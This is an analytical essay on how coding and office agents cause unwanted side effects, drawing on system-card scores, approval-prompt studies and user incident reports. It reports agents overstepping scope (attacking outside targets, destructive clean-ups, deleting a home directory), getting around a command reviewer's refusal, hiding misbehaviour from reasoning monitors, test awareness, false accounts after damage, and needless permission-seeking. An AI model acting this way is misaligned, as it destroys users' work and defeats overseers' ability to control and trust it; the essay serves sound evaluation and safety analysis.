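An agent that resets the project to its starting state makes the same mistake as the robot that takes the diner's sushi, because both undo a change that somebody else wanted. The new reward pushes the agent towards the inaction baseline, which includes the user's edits but not the agent's. The reward is much narrower than an impact penalty, though. OpenAI protected users' edits because it had seen agents revert them, much as a designer might add a penalty for breaking vases after a robot has broken one.

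OpenAI also built a test that measures how often a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. The table combines the scores from the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card and later ones OpenAI published with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

| Model | Destructive-action avoidance |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 |
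| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 |

The training probably helped, but these scores don't show how much. The Codex-Max card describes the artificial user as part of that model's training, so the closest before-and-after comparison is the rise from 0.70 to 0.75. But Codex-Max also had a newer underlying model and could work on much longer tasks, and OpenAI gives no score for a version trained without the artificial user.

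The largest improvement came with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same training, along with new instructions in Codex's command-line program for the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing. Some of the improvement may therefore come from these instructions rather than the training.

### The preference behind the reward

This reward assumes that users want to keep all their edits. That is usually true, but people also leave test code in a file by mistake or delete half a function with a stray keystroke. The reward treats these edits the same as the ones users want to keep.

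It is still a sensible default because the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Suppose an edit took an hour to make and exists nowhere else, while removing an unwanted edit takes the user ten seconds. If *q* is the probability that the user would be glad to lose the edit, reverting it is worthwhile only if

10*q* > 3600(1 − *q*)

The agent would have to be more than 99.7% sure. If the user could recover the edit from the project's history in one minute, the threshold would fall to about 86%. An agent that always keeps edits will therefore rarely make a serious mistake with unsaved work, but it may be too cautious with work that is easy to restore.

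The assumption that users want everything kept fails more often when the user asks the agent to throw something away. Someone who asks an agent to discard a failed experiment wants it to delete edits, including ones they made themselves. The agent then has to work out which edits belong to the experiment, and a rule to keep everything doesn't help it do that.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 Thinking to undo its own changes after a long task while leaving simulated user work alone. This is a form of offsetting that the user wants. The agent has to track who changed what, because other people or agents may be working on the same files.

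The models scored much lower on this test than on the original. GPT-5.3-Codex, which had scored 0.88 on the original, scored 0.08 for preserving user work and 0.01 for reverting its own changes perfectly. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, did better, with 0.18 and 0.09. GPT-5.4 Thinking reached 0.53 and 0.18 after the new training. Training the earlier models to leave edits alone in one kind of task had evidently not taught them to protect edits during a long clean-up.

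### Avoiding damage and finishing the task

An agent can avoid all damage by doing nothing, as several agents in the grid worlds did when the penalty weight was too high. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) therefore gives two scores for a test in which OpenAI places user changes and data where a model is likely to overwrite them. The first score is the share of runs in which the model overwrites nothing it should have kept. The second is the share in which it also completes the task correctly.

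| Model | Avoids overwriting | Avoids overwriting and completes the task | Task completed, as a share of runs without overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 | 44% |

The gap between the two scores is the share of runs that failed without causing damage. Out of 100 runs, GPT-5.5 would succeed safely in 44, fail harmlessly in 44 and overwrite something in 12. Sol would also succeed safely in 44, but it would fail harmlessly in only 39 and overwrite something in 17.

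OpenAI emphasises that Sol matches GPT-5.5 on the combined score. But a run scores zero whether it accomplishes nothing or destroys the user's work, and most people would much rather it accomplished nothing. If a safe success is worth 1, a harmless failure 0 and a destructive run −*k*, GPT-5.5 averages 0.44 − 0.12*k* and Sol averages 0.44 − 0.17*k*. GPT-5.5 is therefore better for anyone who minds the damage at all, unless Sol completed many of the tasks in which it overwrote something and the user values those results.

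Part of the difference may come from the prompts. OpenAI tested and deployed earlier models with extra instructions to be careful, and trained GPT-5.6 to be careful without them. If GPT-5.5's score still includes the benefit of those instructions, the training replaced most, but not all, of their effect.

The smaller models did worse on both scores, which suggests that some of the damage came from a lack of skill. The theory of side effects mostly concerns an agent that finds the best policy for an incomplete reward. Here the reward includes the user's edits, but Luna still overwrites something in more than a quarter of runs. It may lose track of who made which edits, which a higher penalty weight would not fix.

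### Asking before acting

The surveys found that most people want an agent to ask before it spends money or sends messages. OpenAI trains its models to ask according to a written confirmation policy, which lists the actions that need the user's approval. The GPT-5.6 card reports how well models follow the policy while operating a computer.

| Model | Payments | Important messages | Other actions |
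|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

These scores are far higher than those for avoiding overwriting, probably because a payment is easy to recognise. A "buy" button makes it clear that money is involved, but a command that resets a project looks the same whether or not it will erase someone's work. The category of other actions is broader, and a score of 0.93 could still mean 7 mistakes in every 100 cases.

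A high score means that the model follows the policy, which may differ from what a particular user wants. Since GPT-5.4, developers building on OpenAI's models have been able to write their own confirmation policies. OpenAI said at the time that the training also allowed a separate policy for each user, stricter in some areas, but it did not offer this option at launch. In products that work this way, the developer chooses one level of caution for all its customers, which assumes that users have similar tolerances.

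Agents can also ask for confirmation too often. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI describes a test for agents that avoid work by seeking permission when no policy or ambiguity requires it. The GPT-5.4 card groups such requests with deceptive behaviour, whereas most of the literature on querying treats an unneeded question only as a waste of the user's time. A language model can learn to ask questions to avoid a hard task, so rewarding it for asking during training could make it less useful.

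### A scale based on the reasonable user

Tests of overwriting and confirmation cover damage that OpenAI already had in mind. To look for a wider range of misbehaviour, the company replays its own employees' work with a new model before release. The procedure in the GPT-5.6 card has four steps:

1. Take a real conversation between an employee and a coding agent, and stop it before the agent's last turn.
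2. Have the new model and the old one each produce that turn. Another language model simulates the responses from files and tools, so nothing real changes.
3. Have a monitoring model read the new model's reasoning and classify any misbehaviour on a severity scale from 0 to 4.
4. Compare how often the two models reach each level.

Level 3 covers behaviour that a "reasonable user" would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system, deleting someone's cloud data without asking, or uploading private data to an unapproved service. Most misbehaviour, such as claiming too much confidence in a result, is less severe. Level 4 applies only when the behaviour is part of a broader misaligned plan.

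The phrase "reasonable user" works much like the implied term in a contract. OpenAI doesn't have to list everything people mind, because the monitor can use general knowledge about what is acceptable. But the phrase also replaces many different users with one imaginary person, and no real user rates the severity of the examples. A user with good backups may hardly care about a folder deletion that could lose another user a year's photographs.

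The scale also does not measure the size of the loss. An agent that carelessly deletes an entire database stays at level 3 if it has no wider plan, while a much smaller act can reach level 4 if the agent has one. That makes sense for a company worried about models with hidden aims, but the person who lost the database needs to know how much is gone. The requirement that the user would not anticipate the behaviour causes a similar problem, because people who have seen an agent delete files before may anticipate it and object just as strongly.

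OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and saw an increase of similar size when it monitored employees' use of Sol. It attributes part of the increase to Sol being more likely to keep going when it met an obstacle. Sol also tended to treat anything not explicitly forbidden as allowed. In one case it ran a destructive clean-up on three virtual machines that the user had not named. Training Sol to preserve edits within a project did not make it avoid destructive actions in general.

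#### How rare the serious cases are

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares Sol with Astra, the next model. In a replay of 54,218 tasks, the monitor flagged 73 of Sol's responses at level 3 (0.135%) and 34 of Astra's (0.063%). At those rates, a developer who gives an agent 20 such tasks on each of 250 working days would see about seven level 3 actions a year from Sol and three from Astra. These actions are rare per task, but most heavy users would eventually experience one if their work resembled that of OpenAI's staff.

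Flags at level 1 or 2 were much more common, at 19.46% of tasks for Sol and 13.62% for Astra. But in one category, searching for credentials such as passwords and access keys, the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol.

Several things make the improvement from Sol to Astra less certain than the counts suggest:

- The monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour there. Deletions are probably visible from the actions alone, but subtler misconduct may have escaped notice.
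- Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. Leaving out the tasks where either model showed this awareness made little difference, since Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags. A model can be aware of a test without writing it down, however.
- Each replay covers only one turn. An agent that slightly exceeds its instructions twenty times in a row could do serious damage without any single turn reaching level 3.

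The simulation is fairly convincing. When a model was asked to pick the real conversation from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time for Astra, compared with the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart.

Anthropic, another AI developer, also measures destructive behaviour in its Claude models. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Claude Mythos attempted such behaviour in 0.3% of production cases. This figure can't be compared directly with OpenAI's percentages, because OpenAI's flags also cover behaviour such as misusing credentials and come from its own employees' tasks.

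### Office work with a safe route

OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, web browsing and sales software. The instructions were ambiguous, several files or accounts looked alike, and permissions were complicated. Every task could be completed safely, so all the side effects were avoidable. The table shows OpenAI's reported percentages of unwanted outcomes for Sol and Astra, with and without the confirmation policy in their instructions.

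| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Weakened security | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

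A page of instructions cut Sol's unwanted outcomes by more than half and its unauthorised transactions by four-fifths. Astra did better without the instructions than Sol did with them, so better training can do much of what the instructions do.

The policy was less effective at preventing data leaks. Sol's leak rate fell by only about a third, and Astra's didn't fall at all. An agent can easily detect that it is about to buy something, but it may disclose a confidential figure in an ordinary summary without reaching a point where the policy requires it to ask.

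Zero destructive actions is an excellent result, but such actions were already among the rarest outcomes for Sol. OpenAI also gives no completion rate alongside these percentages, so it is unclear how often Astra found the safe route and how often it just stopped.

### What the agent does after a refusal

A language model may disobey the user's answer, unlike the planners in the querying methods, which always obey it. OpenAI therefore tests what happens after something has stopped the agent.

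In one test, a second model that reviews risky commands rejects the agent's request and tells it not to try anything similar. At its highest reasoning effort, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by submitting a similar command, and in 0.3% of runs it exploited a gap in the reviewer's configuration. Astra never tried to get around the refusal. In another test, the agent received a warning from the environment, such as an "access denied" message. Sol looked for another way to reach its goal in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI wrote both tests after it had finished training Astra, so the results are better evidence of general restraint than scores on a test that resembles the training.

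The much higher rates for warnings are understandable. A programmer who gets an error message usually tries something else, and much of an agent's usefulness depends on doing the same. But the agent has to distinguish a technical fault from a deliberate boundary, and it is often unclear from the error message which it is.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Astra on a harder version of this problem, giving it difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The instructions did not mention the internet. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked outside targets, for example by contributing malicious code to an unrelated open-source project. When the institute changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500.

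A human contractor would not need that instruction, because attacking strangers' software is obviously not allowed. Astra considered the limits of its task but often exceeded them. It tried to ask the user for permission 81% of the time, but 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of these cases, it recognized in its reasoning that the messages were automated. An agent can therefore ask for permission and still act without an answer, which the models of querying don't account for.

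Astra also often suspected that the environment was simulated, and it is unclear whether it would have attacked real targets. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that nobody could be hurt, the test is weaker evidence of how it would treat real strangers. Later that month, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reported that OpenAI was holding back a further model because it did not stay within the scope of its tasks.

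### Files without owners

These tests use an artificial user, so nobody loses real work. The user's edits have no history or deadline, and the tests count overwriting a stray comment the same as overwriting a finished chapter. The results can show that Sol overwrites things more often than GPT-5.5, but not how long people would take to repair the damage or whether they could. Backups also vary widely in quality across real projects, so a model that does well for a careful company may be a poor choice for someone who saves everything in one folder.

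The damage in these tests is also easy to find, because the experimenters planted the vulnerable data and know where to look. In ordinary use, a missing file may go unnoticed for months. Training on planted edits teaches the agent only about the kinds of loss its designers anticipated. Training on complaints from real users would teach it about the losses those users discovered, but neither method covers damage to a colleague's work that the user has never opened.

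Laboratory tests differ most from daily use when the agent asks for confirmation. The confirmation policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% by making it stop and ask, but the benefit to a real customer depends on how the customer responds. A customer who approves a mistaken purchase without reading the request still loses the money, and a test of this kind would presumably record the purchase as authorised.

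## How people answer approval prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. This default produced a lot of data on how people answer approval prompts, and Anthropic has also tested how they respond when the action they are asked to approve is dangerous.

### A dangerous command in an ordinary session

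Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study, working in an environment set up for it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approval prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

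Anthropic compared the testers with a classifier, a language model that reviews each action and either allows or blocks it. Of the 1,053 dangerous commands, the testers refused 143 (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The table shows the full breakdown.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have stopped only 6 more commands, about 5% of the 116 that the classifier missed. The testers did better on the commands that the classifier blocked, refusing nearly 15% of them.

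The refusal rate also fell as sessions went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though some of the fall may have occurred because testers who got through 50 prompts clicked faster from the start.

With this many testers, the sampling error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way, but there are stronger reasons to doubt the result. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the result to explain why it was making the classifier the default. It describes the commands only as clearly dangerous, so outsiders can't judge how clear the danger was. A reviewer who refused every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier stopped in the experiment.

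The testers also had nothing of their own at risk. A developer who could lose unsaved work would probably read the prompts more carefully, but people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual. The refusal rate in daily work could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%, but it would have to be several times higher for approval prompts to be a dependable safeguard.

### Approving, rejecting and switching prompts off

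In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. These rates don't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts, because most commands are harmless. If 1% of commands were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 99%.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of single actions. Since they are clearly willing to say no, the lower rate suggests that they approve some actions out of habit. But a plan covers much more of the task, so there is more to disagree with, and users may reject a good plan just to refine it. The difference in rates therefore can't show how many approvals of single actions were careless.

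Many users avoid approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. Nearly half of active command-line users have written a rule that approves some commands in advance. Many of these rules allow any Python program to run, which is almost the same as allowing everything, since a Python program can also delete files.

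Users seem to rely more on automatic approval as they gain experience. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, an earlier Anthropic study, found that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. This casts doubt on the assumption that real users will keep giving feedback like the artificial users in the grid worlds, who answered thousands of questions at a constant rate.

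### Approval fatigue in independent studies

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to prompts after answering many of them. Developers report it in surveys run outside Anthropic. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 107 practitioners answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

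In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers in a survey how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Of these developers, 64% often did so for at least one type. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

Among developers who closely reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't know of one. Knowing about a problem probably didn't make them careless. People who rely heavily on agents may both hear about more problems and approve more actions,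 although the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

Developers who inspected the line-by-line changes to their files were less likely to approve destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that these changes give developers something concrete to check, which many prompts do not. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviews existing products and finds that most of their prompts show a raw command on a single line, the least informative format in use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but, if approved, allows whatever code is inside the script to run.

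In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) blame the design of agents more than their users. They argue that companies tell users to check everything but give them almost no way to do so, and that using automation for a long time weakens the skills that checking requires.

#### When people expect trouble

People can recognise dangerous commands when they are looking for them. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed about 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. In Yan's simulated day, a group of 34 people had to decide on every action. The table compares both groups with Anthropic's testers.

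| Source | Who answered | Share of prompts that people should have refused | How many of those they refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Paid testers | One planted prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Yan | People outside the software industry | 7 of 18, all unrequested actions | 59.6% |
| Wauters | Players of a browser game | About 34% | About two-thirds, and 88% of obviously destructive commands |

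The comparison is rough, because an unrequested action in Yan's study could be as mild as a phone call. Still, the game's players stopped 88% of obviously destructive commands, so most of Anthropic's testers probably knew enough to spot one. The players knew that threats were coming, and about one command in three was a threat. The testers' situation is closer to ordinary development work, where harmful commands are rare.

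People who catch every threat often block many safe commands too. Players caught every threat in about 35% of game sessions, but in only about 21% did they also block no more than a fifth of the safe commands. An owner who answered as players did in the remaining 14% or so would protect the files but get less work out of the agent.

### Three reasons to click "approve"

A click on "approve" could mean at least three things:

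- **Tolerance.** The user understood what the action would do and accepts it.
- **Trust.** The user didn't work out what the action would do, but believes the agent has good reasons for it.
- **Inattention.** The user clicked without taking in the request.

People in Yan's study probably gave many of their approvals because they could tolerate the action. The prompts described each action in ordinary language, and approval rates varied widely between actions. Of the 34 people who decided on every action, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, 35% let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. If people hadn't been reading the prompts, they would have approved all three at about the same rate.

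*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence of trust. In the study, 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose code sometimes contained a hidden error that passed the supplied checks. Participants failed to fix the error in 43 of 71 tasks, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Many looked at the code, found it plausible and believed it was correct. They had to be satisfied with it before handing it over, so these were not accidental approvals.

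A visible failure made people more suspicious, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the task came straight after one with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but one success may be enough to restore a person's trust.

The falling refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment looks like inattention, although trust could produce the same pattern. After 50 harmless prompts, a tester has good evidence that the agent rarely does anything dangerous, and so has less reason to read the next prompt. Testers may also have tolerated deletions because losing something in a test environment does them no harm. The experiment recorded only their clicks, so its data can't distinguish between these explanations.

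How long people take to answer would help show whether an approval reflects tolerance of a side effect. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, while their confidence was about the same in both. A product could likewise record how long a prompt stayed on the screen and whether the user opened the details, since an approval after half a second is hardly evidence of tolerance.

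### What an agent would learn from the clicks

Some methods that learn from approval record a penalty of zero for every approved action. If users answered like Anthropic's testers, these methods would record no penalty for about 86 of every 100 dangerous actions shown to users.

When owners rarely refuse, the effect on the robot's behaviour can be large. Suppose a robot asks many owners whether it may dirty their rugs, and all of them think the dirt is as bad as 10 extra steps. If the robot records 10 for each refusal and 0 for each approval, and the owners refuse only 13.6% of the time, it learns an average penalty of 1.36. Going round the rug takes 2 extra steps, so the robot crosses it, although every owner would prefer it to go round.

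More answers would only bring the average closer to 1.36. If the extra questions also tired the owners until they refused only 5% of the time, the learned penalty would fall to 0.5.

An agent that knew how often people miss things could interpret their answers more sensibly. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the user minds an action. Suppose also that people refuse 13.6% of the actions they mind and, as a rough guess based on Anthropic's usage data, 3% of the ones they don't. After an approval, the probability that the user minds the action is

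0.5 × 0.864 / (0.5 × 0.864 + 0.5 × 0.97) = 0.47

After a refusal, it is

0.5 × 0.136 / (0.5 × 0.136 + 0.5 × 0.03) = 0.82

An agent can therefore learn a lot from a refusal but almost nothing from an approval. Anand and Saisubramanian's agent records nothing when nobody answers, and an agent should treat a hurried approval in nearly the same way.

The refusal rate would have to be estimated, since it differs between people and changes during a session. One possibility is to occasionally show each user a fake prompt with a known right answer, as Anthropic did with its testers. Ghosal and colleagues similarly suggest that a robot should measure a person's reliability before learning from their feedback. But users might reasonably resent being tested, and once they expected fake prompts, they might answer them differently from real ones.

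Some permission systems use past approvals to predict future ones. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns product makers that people may approve requests repeatedly because they are tired or facing a deadline. A system that learns from these approvals could permanently allow actions that a user accepted only under those conditions.

Even a refusal can be ambiguous, because someone who refuses a command may object to that command alone or to the whole approach, and a yes-or-no prompt doesn't show which. One interviewee refused several of a coding agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals.

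### When users interrupt

Users can also stop or correct an agent without waiting for a prompt. This takes more effort than clicking "approve", so it is better evidence that they mind something. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, even though they approved fewer actions individually. They had apparently moved from checking each step to watching for problems.

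*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers. In sessions with Claude Code, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and after about 46% of prompts they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. These developers are early adopters who agreed to share their logs, so other users may behave differently.

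Most of this feedback seems to be about the task. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervene, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. About half (51%) intervened because the agent had changed more than they asked, which is the reason closest to a side effect. Only 34% intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

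*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) found that people who use agents on websites intervened for similar reasons. They mostly stepped in to correct errors, get the agent unstuck or enforce a preference it had ignored, such as a price limit. Sometimes they took over to prevent a mistake they couldn't undo, particularly if the agent had already made errors on that task.

An agent could learn more from these interruptions than from a long list of approvals, but it would mainly learn about damage that users can see while it works. It should not treat the absence of an interruption as approval, because users have turned the prompts off in a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions, and some of them are presumably not watching.

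### A classifier in place of the user

Anthropic's solution is to stop asking about most actions. Since August 2026, new sessions on several of its plans have started in auto mode, in which a classifier decides. The process has three levels:

1. Actions that only read or search, and those the user has specifically allowed, go ahead. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as the ones for any Python program.
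2. Changes to files inside the current project also go ahead, because the user can review them later in the project's history.
3. The classifier judges everything else, including shell commands and changes outside the project.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because those could lead it to a bad decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

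Cursor, a code editor with its own agent, has made a similar change. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes a classifier instructed to be lenient when the stakes are low and cautious when they are high. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. It is now the default for new users.

#### Does it prevent more harm?

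Anthropic compared the two systems in real use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that allow the use of their data. It used a language model to rate the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Scores of 7 or higher counted as serious harm, such as deleting rows from a company's live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier.

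These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, which are not a random sample. Suppose the pipeline flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 classifier sessions. About 6 per 10,000 manual sessions would then be seriously harmful, compared with 7 per 10,000 classifier sessions, so the classifier would be slightly worse overall. Anthropic doesn't report how often each kind of session is flagged. Users also chose their own mode, and those with access to important databases may have been more likely to keep manual approval. The grading model may also have made mistakes.

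The comparison is consistent with the experiment, and a classifier that checks every command probably prevents more serious harm than a person who reads few of them. It is less clear that the classifier prevents more harm than a careful person. In earlier tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's employees, but it allowed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic said at the time that switching to the classifier was arguably a step backwards for someone who reviewed every action carefully.

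In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Like an agent that learns from careless approvals, the classifier can treat something that resembles consent as consent to the damage.

#### Whose idea of harm?

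Users who answer prompts can at least apply their own tolerance for harm. The classifier instead starts from more than twenty rules written by Anthropic, which cover actions such as destroying data, weakening security, running untrusted code and interfering with other people's work. Users can add or remove rules, list the services they trust and state what they want in their messages, but anyone who keeps the default settings relies on Anthropic's general idea of harm.

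Auto mode suits severe damage, which nearly everyone minds, but not milder effects on which people disagree. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* gave an agent full permission and found that it had created extra files and rewritten the project's introduction. Auto mode would normally allow both changes because they are inside the project, even though some users would be furious about the new introduction and others would welcome it.

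The rules also protect people who never see the prompt, a clear advantage over individual approval. By default, the classifier blocks changes to shared resources and to jobs that the agent didn't start, even if the user wouldn't care about a colleague's lost work. It therefore relies less on the assumption that the user speaks for everyone affected.

Whether a classifier should block an action or ask the user about it depends on how the user would answer. In another part of Yan's experiment, a model screened the actions and sent all seven unrequested ones to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Participants felt about equally in control whether they decided on every action, decided only on those the model sent them, or used rules they had written. However, the group that used rules stopped the fewest unrequested actions.

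Blocking avoids this problem, but a user who sees no prompts gives the agent no approvals or refusals to learn from. The agent can then learn which side effects the user tolerates only from instructions, interruptions and complaints.

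## Case reports of damage by deployed agents

Researchers have begun to collect public complaints from users who lost work to software agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. The reports cover 13 products, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

### What the reports describe

Of the 290 reports, 205 come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. The rest come from social media, product forums, blog posts and a public database of security flaws. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand to define their categories, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

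Of the 290 reports, 158 are classed as incidents with confirmed harm and 49 as exploits, in which someone demonstrated a way to attack an agent. The other 83 describe weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. The table covers the 207 incidents and exploits, and each row omits reports that lacked the information needed for that row.

| Question | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Overwrote files 44%, deleted them 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
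| Did the harm extend outside the project? | Yes 42%, no 58% |
| How did the agent react? | Carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, apologised 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| When did the user notice? | Immediately 83%, later 10%, never 8% |
| Could the user recover? | Easily 31%, with a lot of effort 29%, only partly 17%, not at all 23% |

The 42% includes damage to system and personal files, and leaks of secrets such as passwords. But more than half of the reports describe harm that stayed inside the project, where Codex's sandbox and Anthropic's auto mode let an agent edit files.

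An owner can't undo a password leak, but a penalty for changing the environment would not cover it, because sending a copy of the password to an attacker leaves every file as it was.

The researchers attribute 130 of the 290 reports at least partly to a wrong action by the model. In 50 of these, the model understood the task but did more than the user asked. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. In 27, the model mishandled a command. One agent trying to delete a file named "~" deleted the user's home directory, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory. As with some of the overwriting in OpenAI's tests, a better penalty wouldn't necessarily prevent such mistakes.

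### Why the reports cannot show how often damage happens

The study doesn't count the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so it can't give a rate of damage. It also can't rank the products. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Copilot in 28, but the difference may only reflect how many people use each product and where they complain about it.

People are also more likely to report some kinds of damage than others. Someone who restores a file in ten seconds probably won't write about it, so the share of accidents that cause permanent loss may be well below the 40% in the reports. The reports probably understate how often damage goes unnoticed, because people can't report a loss they haven't discovered. Security researchers reported the 8% of cases in which the victim never noticed.

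Suppose users notice 1,000 losses immediately and another 1,000 months later. They report one in ten of the first group but only one in fifty of the second, because by then most can't tell what deleted the file. That makes 100 reports of losses noticed immediately and 20 of losses noticed late. Losses noticed immediately would make up 83% of the reports, as they do in the study, even though they were only half of all losses.

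These reports are therefore weak evidence for the assumption that users notice side effects. They do show that users can't rely on the agent to report them. In about two-thirds of the cases where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as normal. Right after erasing a file, one agent reported that no problems had occurred.

### A deleted home directory

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026), an entry in a public register of harm involving AI, describes a much larger loss. On 10 July 2026, the AI investor and startup founder Matt Shumer was using GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Ultra mode, which gives the agent a lot of autonomy. During a clean-up task, a helper agent reviewing the work reportedly got a directory's location wrong and ran a command to delete Shumer's home directory. Shumer stopped it, but most of the files were already gone.

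Willison (2026) reproduces an explanation from Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team at OpenAI. Sottiaux said OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" of unexpected deletions. These most commonly happened when the user had given Codex full access to the computer without switching on the sandbox or auto-review, which checks risky actions. The model tried to change $HOME, which stores the location of the user's home directory, to point to a temporary directory. It then deleted the real home directory, which Sottiaux called "an honest mistake".

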